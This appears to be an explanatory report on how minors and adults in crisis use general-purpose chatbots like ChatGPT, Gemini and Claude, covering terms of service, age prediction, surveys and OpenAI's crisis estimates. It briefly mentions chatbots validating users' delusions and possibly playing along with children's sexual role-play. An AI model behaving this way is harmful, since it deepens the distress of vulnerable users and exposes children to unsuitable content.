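# General-purpose chatbots used by people outside their declared audience

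## What is a chatbot's declared audience, and how can its real users differ?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers for almost any task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People write or speak to them in ordinary language, and can use the same product to draft a letter, get an explanation of a theorem or discuss a divorce. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI are a separate category because their makers design or market them for friendship, romance or role-play.

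A chatbot's declared audience is the group of people its company says the product is for. That statement affects the safeguards the company builds, the age rating an app store displays and some of the company's legal duties. Many chatbot users fall outside the declared audience, including children below the minimum age, teenagers whose accounts carry an adult's birth date, adults in a mental health crisis and people with little companionship besides the chatbot. A product with a mass audience could hardly avoid this, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

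### Where companies declare an audience

Companies declare a chatbot's audience in its terms of use, its marketing, its app-store listing, and the risk documents and safety tests behind its release. The declared audience is not always the same across these sources.

Terms of use state a chatbot's declared audience most explicitly. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18 for Claude, or the local age of consent to such services where that is higher. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, or the age at which their country lets them consent, and to have a parent's or guardian's permission if they are under 18. Separate terms cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google sets the minimum age for Gemini at 13 on a personal or school account and 18 on a work account. The minimum of 13 varies by country. Google lists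 the minimum age for managing one's own account as 14 in Austria and South Korea, 15 in Vietnam and 16 in Croatia.

Parents can also give children below the minimum age access to Gemini through Family Link, Google's app for supervising a child's account, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. *Gemini Under 13*, a review by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, describes this version as the first major chatbot intended for children under 13. The reviewers found that its extra filters still let through material unsuitable for younger children. In a troubleshooting note for the Gemini web app, Google still tells readers that accounts under Family Link cannot open it, which contradicts other Google help pages.

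OpenAI and Anthropic both require users to give accurate information when they register. A child who enters a false birth date therefore breaks the contract, but the contract alone doesn't stop anyone from registering.

A company can market its chatbot to people whom its terms previously only allowed to use it. OpenAI's terms already allowed 13-year-old users in January 2026. In August the company launched a version for them, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents it as a study aid, with quizzes, step-by-step help and reminders for pupils who seem to want only the answer. Google's advice to parents covers what children might use Gemini for, as well as their age. Google suggests that a child ask why the sky is blue or how long dinosaurs lived, and warns that Gemini is "not a person to confide in".

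In an app store, a chatbot's declared audience is given as an age rating, which is set through a separate procedure. The store may also have an age on record for the person downloading the app. Some US states now require app stores to verify users' ages and send developers an age band, known as an age signal. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app uses this signal to turn away people the store has identified as under 18. If the store has the wrong age, Anthropic cannot correct it, and the user has to contact Apple or Google.

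Risk documents and safety tests get less attention, but they show which users a company had in mind when it checked the product. If testers assume an adult user in every conversation, good results are weak evidence of how safe the product is for a 14-year-old. With the August launch, OpenAI added tests for under-18s to its system cards, the documents in which it reports how its models perform. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content.

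Each of these declarations applies to a product, and several products can run on the same model. Anthropic bars minors from its own Claude app, but other organisations may build services for children on its models. Anthropic asks those organisations to add safeguards such as age verification because it considers them best placed to know how their users behave.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Claude's terms don't allow a 15-year-old to have an account. If one does, Anthropic can find the account and close it, or it could change its terms and build a version for teenagers. Until it does either, the teenager is using a product made for adults. A risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude checks users' ages inconsistently during conversations, and that users can get round the check by opening a new chat. Even when the check worked, Claude's answers could be too complex, too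 detailed or too mature for a teenager.

ChatGPT's terms, by contrast, allow the same 15-year-old to use it if a parent agrees, and OpenAI has built a version for her age. But if her account carries an adult's birth date, she may get the adult version instead. Since she is entitled to use ChatGPT, the remedy is to move her to the right version rather than close her account. To do that, OpenAI has to sort its accounts by age. Its check can mistakenly treat a person under 18 as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a misfiled adult).

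Age checks do not protect adults who are suicidal, psychotic, or so isolated that the chatbot has replaced other people in their lives. They gave their true birth dates, and the terms of service allow them to use the chatbot. Their condition can also change, so someone who was well when they signed up in March may be in crisis by June. A company can make the product safe for such people without knowing who they are, or it can try to recognise a crisis from what they write.

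At least one company, OpenAI, expects these adults to use its chatbot and has partly provided for them. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keep advertisements out of conversations that involve a suicide crisis, serious mental distress, grief or loneliness, or that show "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". OpenAI also offers adults an optional feature, Trusted Contact, which may notify one person they have chosen if the system identifies a serious concern about suicide. But the advertising rule doesn't change the conversation itself, and Trusted Contact helps only people who have somebody to name and set it up beforehand.

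The categories can overlap. A suicidal 15-year-old using Claude is both under age and in crisis. Closing her account enforces the terms of service but does not help with the crisis, and it may end the only conversation in which she has mentioned it.

### One false birth date

A girl born in the spring of 2014 would be 12 in December 2026. If she signed up for ChatGPT's free plan that month and entered 2004 as her birth year instead of 2014, her account would give her age as 22.

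The age she claimed most directly affects the content she sees. Had she claimed to be 13, OpenAI would have placed her in ChatGPT for Teens automatically. That version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also instructs the model in that version to avoid romantic language and not to encourage emotional dependence. Because she claimed to be 22, she starts in the adult version, which has OpenAI's general safeguards but not the additional ones for teenagers.

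In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it would estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, in addition to asking for a birth date. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate is based on signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed, and it can override the stated birth date. But the system sorts accounts only into under 18 and 18 or over. If it identifies a girl under 13 as a minor, her account stays active and moves to the version for 13- to 17-year-olds. She is then better protected, although the terms still exclude her.

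An adult whom the system has mistaken for a minor has a reason to correct the error, because proving his age removes the restrictions. He can do so with a live selfie or an identity document, through an outside company called Persona. A minor mistaken for an adult is unlikely to correct the error, because she would only gain restrictions. Complaints from users will therefore reveal misclassified adults far more readily than misclassified minors.

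Her parents also lose access to parental controls. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree, and that either can end the link. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice or image generation, and receive a notice if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. These controls are part of the teen version. If OpenAI starts treating a linked account as belonging to someone 18 or older, the controls and notices stop. The girl's account is treated as an adult's from the start, so her parents have neither. OpenAI leaves open the possibility that a parent could invite the holder of such an account to link again, but the girl's parents would first have to know that her account exists, and she would have to accept.

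The false birth date also affects advertising. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that the Free and Go plans may carry advertisements in regions where the company has introduced them, but that accounts it identifies as under 18 get none. OpenAI identifies those accounts by the age on the account and, where available, by age prediction. Unless age prediction identifies the girl as under 18, she can see advertisements, and if personalisation is on, her past chats may help to select them. OpenAI bars some categories for everyone, including alcohol, gambling and dating apps, so the false date does not expose her to those.

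Finally, relying on self-reported age limits what anyone can learn from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI publishes usage data under the name Signals, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) offer to outside researchers in *Download data and methodology*. For an edition that ran to December 2025, OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations from each month and left out users who had reported an age under 18. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also excludes under-18s from its counts. The age breakdown in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only users who reported an age, and the youngest group that OpenAI has charted is 18 to 24. These statistics therefore omit a 13-year-old who reports their real age but can count the girl who says she is 22 as a young adult. Even if age prediction later moves her account, a rule based on self-reported age would keep her among the adults.

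Stated ages are a poor guide to excluded users as a whole, since those users have a reason to hide. Character.AI, a companion app, offers a comparison. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) studied 4,172 self-introductions on the app's official Discord server, a chat forum for its keenest users. In these, 2,088 people gave an age between 13 and 17, and 22 gave an age under 13, although the app's minimum was 13. The number of users under 13 who did not disclose their age is unknown.

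### Why a general-purpose product makes this harder

Products in other industries also reach the wrong people, but they usually carry more information than a chatbot does about who should use them. A toy's part sizes, difficulty and box picture all indicate the age it is meant for. A medicine has an indication and a dose, and patients often have to get it through a doctor or pharmacist. Product law relies on such signs to determine a product's intended purpose.

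Users of a general-purpose chatbot decide what it is for, one message at a time. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. People of any age and in any state of mind want those things. A question about quadratic equations may come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and a question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous may come from a nursing student, a worried father or someone who intends to take that much. The product's design does not distinguish between these users, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the message alone.

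The setting in which someone used a chatbot used to be a slightly better guide to whether they were an adult. An employer who issues a work account generally knows that the holder is an adult, but nobody has to vouch for the holder of a personal account. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%, so a smaller share of use now takes place in a setting where an employer could vouch for the user.

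Chatbot versions for teenagers and children have recognisable features, such as study modes and break reminders. But users see these features only after the company has assigned an age to their account, so the features can't help the company determine that age. Some parts of Gemini's web app work without signing in, while Google's added filters for minors apply to minors who are signed in. A 10-year-old on the family laptop can therefore use Gemini without lying about her age, because Google never asked for it. OpenAI has the same problem with advertising, so it shows people who use ChatGPT without logging in only advertisements suitable for all ages.

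## How many minors use general-purpose chatbots, and what for?

About two-thirds of American teenagers use AI chatbots, and around half of children aged 9 to 12 have tried one. ChatGPT is the most popular by a wide margin, and the most common uses are schoolwork, information and entertainment. These estimates come from researchers outside the companies, who have relied on surveys and on usage records from a monitoring app that parents install on children's phones and tablets. OpenAI's usage study leaves out users who say they are minors, although ChatGPT reportedly has 100 million weekly users under 18.

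### What teenagers report

Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, reported that 64% of the teenagers surveyed used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. The figures come from a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, ran between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The polling company Ipsos reached the teenagers through parents on a panel that it recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random.

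Teenagers mostly used general-purpose products. Among them, 59% used ChatGPT, 23% used Gemini, 20% used Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's social apps, and 14% used Microsoft's Copilot. Only 9% used Character.AI, the one companion chatbot on Pew's list.

In a Pew survey, 3% of US teenagers said they used Claude, although Anthropic's terms exclude everyone under 18. The US has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so 3% would be about 600,000 teenagers. The estimate is rough because only about 40 respondents reported using Claude. Pew also asked whether they ever used it, so the figure could include teenagers who tried it once.

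Chatbot use rises with age, from 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds to 68% of those aged 15 to 17. Teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more were more likely than those in poorer households to use ChatGPT (62% versus 52%), but less likely to use Character.AI (7% versus 14%). A sample of well-off families would therefore make companion chatbots look less popular than they are.

In the same survey, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. Parents who don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot have probably not given the permission that OpenAI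 requires.

### Children below the minimum age

Pew's sample starts at 13, the usual minimum age. For younger children, the best source is Common Sense Media, which published two national surveys in 2026. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. The polling firm SSRS reached them in March through parents on its own panel (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). Of the 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used an AI chatbot, compared with 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

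The second survey, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, and covered 1,211 children in the same age range. It found that nearly half of the youngest group had used one, a lower share than in the first survey. The share was 36% at age 9, 55% at age 11 and 73% at age 13. The survey reported on AI use in children's free time, so it may have missed some who used a chatbot only for school. Its figures for single years of age are also imprecise. If the ages were evenly spread, it included about 135 nine-year-olds, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way.

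Both surveys still suggest that millions of American children use chatbots before they turn 13. Google allows some of that use through Family Link. But when Common Sense Media asked all its respondents which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, which has no version for children under 13, and 24% named one of Google's products, including the summaries in its search results.

Minors who have used a chatbot don't necessarily use one regularly. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly, compared with 47% of teenagers. Children who had used it the day before the survey spent about an hour on it, regardless of age.

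A third American figure is higher still, but it does not represent the whole country. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of some 5,500 pupils surveyed by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, had used a chatbot. The Jed Foundation (2026) collected its data in 21 schools and school districts enrolled in one of its own programmes. These were not chosen at random and may differ from others.

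### Turning to a chatbot with personal problems

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, and several universities and hospitals have twice surveyed young people about using generative AI for mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in February and March 2025. The questions avoided clinical terms so that 12-year-olds would understand, and asked about "advice or help" when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The survey found that 13.1%, or about 5.4 million young people in the US, had used generative AI for this.

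*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million, by November 2025. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each survey had only about 1,000 respondents and the second changed the wording slightly, adding stress to the list of feelings.

The share of all young people who asked for such advice at least monthly was similar in the two surveys, at 8.6% in the first and 8.2% in the second. Among those who had asked for it at all, the monthly share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. If the two surveys are comparable, the growth in use came almost entirely from people who ask less than once a month.

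Both headline figures include adults aged 18 to 21, who were the most likely to have sought advice from a chatbot. In the second survey, 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 (10%) and 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 (19%) had done so, before weighting. Across all ages, 63.3% of those who had sought advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult, so parents' reports are a poor way to count this use.

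British figures are similar. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 25% had used a chatbot for mental health advice or support, compared with 22% who had used a mental health website and 15% who had used a mental health app.

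*Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools in the 2024/25 school year. Nearly three-quarters used generative AI at least once or twice a year, and 25.5% used it daily. About 29% had used it for advice of any kind and 21% for "social reasons". Daily use was highest in the youngest year group, at 34.9%, compared with about 24% in the two year groups above. The sample is unusual, since 72% of the pupils were of Pakistani heritage and 88% lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods, but other surveys seldom include many such pupils.

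Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that 46% of Brazilian teenagers and 20% of French teenagers used chatbots daily.

Surveys differ on how many minors talk to chatbots about personal matters. Pew found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, while Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Part of the gap arises because Pew's percentage is of all teenagers, not just those who use AI. As a share of all the children in its survey, Common Sense Media's figure is about 32%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. A boy who complains to ChatGPT about a quarrel with his brother has discussed a personal problem, but he may not think of it as seeking emotional support.

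Children who turn to AI for emotional support are more likely than others to be having a hard time. In Common Sense Media's survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The Jed Foundation found that pupils who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who led that research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed pupils turn to AI.

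### What monitored phones recorded

Children answering a survey may misremember their chatbot use or hesitate to admit breaking an age rule. Two studies avoid these problems by using data from Aura, a US company that sells a parental monitoring app for about $5 to $16 a month. The app can replace the keyboard on a child's phone or tablet with one that records what the child types and in which app.

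*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured how many children used AI apps and for how long. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the study covered 6,488 children aged 4 to 17, each with at least 14 days of keyboard data and about 141 days on average.

Nearly a third of the children (31.9%) had used a generative AI app. The share was 9.4% at ages 8 to 9, 20.5% at ages 10 to 12, 42.0% at ages 13 to 14 and 50.4% at ages 15 to 17. Among those aged 4 to 7, 12 of 215 children had some recorded use.

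Most of the children used these apps very little. The median user averaged 0.18 minutes a day (about 11 seconds), or about 25 minutes over 141 days. The mean was much higher, at 2.37 minutes a day, because a few children used AI heavily. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. Few children's use was therefore close to the mean, and any harm that depends on long use would fall on a small minority.

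ChatGPT was again by far the most popular, used by 78.8% of the children who used any AI app. The homework app Gauth was used by 10.6%, and two companion chatbots, PolyBuzz and Character.AI, by 8.3% and 6.2%. The method somewhat favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers could detect it from both the keyboard and internet traffic, but could detect the other apps only from the keyboard.

The recorded shares are well below those in the surveys. This is partly because the surveys came later, when more children had taken up chatbots, and partly because the researchers could see mobile apps but not websites, and typing but not speech. Gemini, for example, appeared for only 0.9% of the children in the Aura sample, while 23% of teenagers told Pew a few months later that they used it. Growth over those months is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and many children probably reach Gemini through a browser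 or a school computer. Maheux and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, which seems right for the number of users.

### What the children typed

The second study, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), analysed text that 3,363 Aura users typed into at least one of 88 generative AI apps between January and September 2025. Of these users, 818 had a recorded age under 13.

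The researchers divided the data into user-app-days, each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. There were 42,355 of these, too many to read by hand, so the researchers had an OpenAI language model assign themes to each. A user-app-day received a theme if any of its text fitted, and it could receive several.

To check the method, two people first coded 200 records each, including 40 that both coded. On those 40 they agreed 80% of the time, or 96.1% if each yes-or-no decision about a theme counts separately. The second figure overstates their agreement, because most themes are absent from most records and two coders will often agree on "no". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged a respectable 0.704, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

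The coders then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared the model's labels with the coders' final labels for the 360 records. The model's macro-F1 score was 0.807 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, and the macro version gives every theme equal weight. This average does not show how well the model did on each theme, and rare themes are the hardest to check. If the 360 records resembled the full data, only about 11 of them involved support for sadness or anxiety.

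The results appear below. The last column divides the number of user-app-days with a theme by the number of children who ever showed it.

| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days | Days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool | 83.1% | 62.2% | 9.4 |
| Greeting or nothing of substance | 33.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 25.3% | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| Violence | 20.9% | 15.3% | 9.2 |
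| General role-play | 18.5% | 8.8% | 6.0 |
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 15.1% | 11.8 |
| Sexual information or images | 15.7% | 3.2% | 2.6 |
| Practice for social situations | 15.4% | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 8.4% | 7.1 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12.4% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 8.2% | 1.5% | 2.3 |

Some labels sound more alarming than their definitions. "Violence" includes a punch in an invented fight scene, and the sexual information theme would include a question about what a condom is. Sexual role-play is narrower, since it requires explicit content over at least two turns. It often occurred on the same days as violence, and the researchers noticed many explicit scenes that combined the two.

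Younger children used the apps less as tools and more for role-play. At ages 16 and 17, 80% of user-app-days involved use as a tool and 6% to 8% involved violence. Below age 12, tool use fell to about half, violence rose to between 15% and 24%, and sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days. These percentages do not describe typical 10-year-olds, because they come from 429 children who already used AI apps, and a few who role-played every day could account for much of the activity.

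Children mostly used general-purpose chatbots as tools, while role-play was common on companion chatbots such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. But ChatGPT had so many more users that many children also used it for personal conversations. They included more than 250 of the 417 who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on any app, more than 450 of the 852 who talked to a chatbot as a friend, and more than 100 of the 497 who took part in romantic role-play. A rule that covered only companion chatbots would therefore miss most of the children who sought emotional support.

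### Shares of users and shares of activity

Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness appears on about 3% of user-app-days but for 12.4% of users. Both figures are correct. They differ because the children who sought this support did so on only about three days each, while the average child in the study had 12.6 user-app-days. The relation is:

share of activity = share of users × (days with the theme per user who showed it ÷ days per user overall)

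Support for sadness or anxiety therefore makes up about 3% of activity (12.4% × 3.1 ÷ 12.6). Sexual role-play involved 16.2% of children and makes up 15.1% of activity. These two shares are close because the children who engaged in it did so on nearly 12 days each. Sexual role-play is about five times as common as support for sadness or anxiety when measured by activity, but only about 1.3 times as common when measured by the number of children.

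The share of users better indicates how many children need a chatbot to respond well when they are unhappy, while the share of activity is more useful for estimating how much material a monitoring system would have to review. If a company reports only the share of activity, a need that many users have occasionally can look negligible.

Counting messages usually makes such a need look even smaller. If a boy sends 40 messages about homework and one about feeling lonely, the day counts in full towards the 3%, but only one message in 41 concerns loneliness. The share of users who raise a personal problem depends on how long researchers observe them. Half of the children in the study had four user-app-days or fewer, and some of them would probably have raised one in a longer record.

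The definition of mental health use can affect an estimate as much as the unit counted. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection, which is not a sample of minors. Conversations in which real people explicitly sought help with a psychological problem made up 0.21% of the total, while conversations that touched on mental health at all made up 4.90%, about 23 times as many.

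The telemetry shows less support-seeking than Pew's survey, even when both are measured as a share of chatbot users. Pew's 12% of all teenagers is about 19% of those who use chatbots, compared with 12.4% of the children in the Aura data. This may be because the Aura sample is younger and its records are shorter and incomplete. Maheux and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some children cope with distress through role-play and never explicitly ask for help.

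### Limits of the Aura data

The two Aura studies draw on the same pool of customers, so they do not confirm each other independently. These families pay for monitoring, and the researchers know almost nothing about them beyond the child's year of birth. Maheux and colleagues argue that risky use is probably more common among children whose parents watch them less, which would mean the studies underestimate it. That is plausible, but parents may also buy a monitoring app because a child is already in trouble, which would make the studies overestimate it. The keyboard is optional, and a child with something to hide has a reason to switch it off.

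Some of the recorded ages are wrong. The second study lists eight users as one year old. A parent may have entered the wrong birth year, or an older sibling may have been typing on a shared tablet. Such errors make the results for the youngest group, aged 9 or under, the least reliable in the study, because it has only 98 users.

Both studies also have commercial ties to the product. Five of the first study's eight authors worked full time for Aura, including the two who did the statistical analysis, and four of those five also co-wrote the second. Aura benefits when parents worry about what their children do online. However, the first study prominently reports its least worrying result, the median of 11 seconds a day.

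The keyboard records only the child's side of the conversation. If a 12-year-old typed a sexual message into ChatGPT, the data do not show whether the chatbot refused, played along or had raised the subject itself. The studies can therefore show what children type into general-purpose chatbots, but not how well the safeguards work.

Finally, both studies leave out chatbots inside apps with another main purpose, such as Snapchat's My AI and the assistant in Meta's apps. This is a large omission, since 20% of teenagers in Pew's survey used Meta AI. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 pupils at five Flemish secondary schools in August and September 2023, within months of My AI's release to all Snapchat users. Of these pupils, 69.8% had already sent My AI a message, and younger pupils were more likely to have done so.

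## How many users are in crisis or isolated, and what do company figures show?

OpenAI estimated that in late 2025, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. Many more adults, including about one in ten in the US, use chatbots for emotional support without being in a crisis. Nobody has counted how many users are isolated, but researchers have tested how chatbots affect loneliness. Two trials from 2026 found that people felt lonelier when they used AI more.

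### OpenAI's crisis estimates

The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. It reports three kinds of warning sign, each as a share of the users active in a given week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to the technology news site Futurism. The head counts below are the shares multiplied by that total.

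| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding the three counts may count some people more than once. The number of people with at least one sign would be about 1.2 million if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and just under 3 million if they didn't overlap at all.

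Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million, half that number. Futurism's figure may mistakenly include people with heightened emotional attachment.

As in the data on children, the shares of activity are lower than the shares of users. For suicide, the share of messages is also based on a broader definition than the share of users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

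OpenAI's third category covers only people who show signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A widower who chats with ChatGPT every evening for company would not necessarily qualify.

All three shares describe a single week. The number of people affected over a year must be higher, but how much higher depends on whether the same people show these signs week after week. OpenAI also did not break the figures down by age, so they don't show how many of the 1.2 million are minors.

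### How reliable the estimates are

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind, which it calls taxonomies, and reviewed them with outside mental health experts. It then used these definitions to measure how often such conversations occur on ChatGPT. They are hard to measure because they are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

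The share of users that a system flags depends on both of its error rates:

flagged share = true share × share of real cases caught + (1 − true share) × share of other users wrongly flagged

If the 0.15% for suicidal planning is simply the share of users whom OpenAI's system flagged, the true share could be higher or lower, depending on the system's error rates. OpenAI did not publish those rates, so the ones used here are invented. If the system caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, the true share would be about 0.06%, or some 450,000 people. If it caught only half of real cases and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users, the true share would be 0.20%, or 1.6 million people. OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change materially.

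A system that scans conversations also can't identify people who don't mention their state of mind, such as someone who is suicidal but asks ChatGPT only for help with a resignation letter.

The estimates don't show what caused anyone's distress either. OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people who were already ill when they first used ChatGPT. Futurism nonetheless called the estimates perhaps the clearest insight so far into crises that unfold after a chatbot has validated a user's delusions.

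OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. An April 2026 article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still used the October figures and a total of 800 million users. If the percentages have stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would add about 150,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has said its future measurements may not be comparable with the October ones, so a new figure might not show whether the problem had grown.

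### What the ChatGPT usage study leaves out

The study by Chatterji and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Automated tools sorted the messages, so the researchers never read them. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. The remaining 11%, which the study calls "Expressing", were mostly personal reflection, exploration and play.

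*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and that just over 1.1 million conversations were sorted by topic.

The 1.9% figure does not measure the share of users. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users for an experiment and found that relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, yet only about a fifth of these people said they had never used AI for social purposes. The automated sorting could also miss some personal conversations, since it might count a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister as writing.

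Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had reported an age under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and conversations that users had deleted. Leaving out minors and deleted chats protects privacy, but the exclusions affect the people who fall outside the declared audience. As in OpenAI's Signals data, children who gave a false birth date are counted as adults, and anything they wrote about being unhappy is counted as an adult's message.

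The other two exclusions probably remove sensitive conversations more often than ordinary ones. A woman who asks about leaving a violent partner has a reason to delete the chat before he sees it, or not to log in at all, while someone asking for a recipe has little reason to do either. So the true share of personal messages is probably above 1.9%, though nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI did not say whether its crisis estimates have the same gaps.

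ChatGPT use has also changed since the study. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports from the Signals data that practical advice had become the largest category by October 2026, at 28.1% of requests. As people use ChatGPT less for drafting and more for advice, it may become harder to tell a practical question from a personal one.

Emotional use appears to have grown as well. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy on Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% late in the period. These figures reflect what enthusiasts choose to post about, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how common such use is.

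In the best comparable study from another company, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", meaning that people wanted things like emotional support, advice or companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). This looks close to the 1.9% for ChatGPT, but Anthropic counted whole conversations instead of messages and used a different definition. In both studies, companies examined their own products using data that outsiders can't check.

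### What adults say they do

Surveys count people, including those who delete their chats. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half used chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of all adults had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. With roughly 270 million adults in the US, that is about 27 million and 11 million people.

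Younger adults were much more likely to do both. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives these shares by age:

| Use | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Pew's companionship figure amounts to about 8% of American chatbot users, around 50 times the share of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI considers potentially too attached. The two figures are compatible because Pew asked whether people ever used a chatbot for company, while OpenAI looked for signs, within one week, that the attachment was displacing other parts of a person's life. Presumably, most people who use a chatbot for company never become that attached.

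Other surveys have found higher rates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites national surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In the UK, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Differences in wording probably explain much of the variation, as they do for teenagers.

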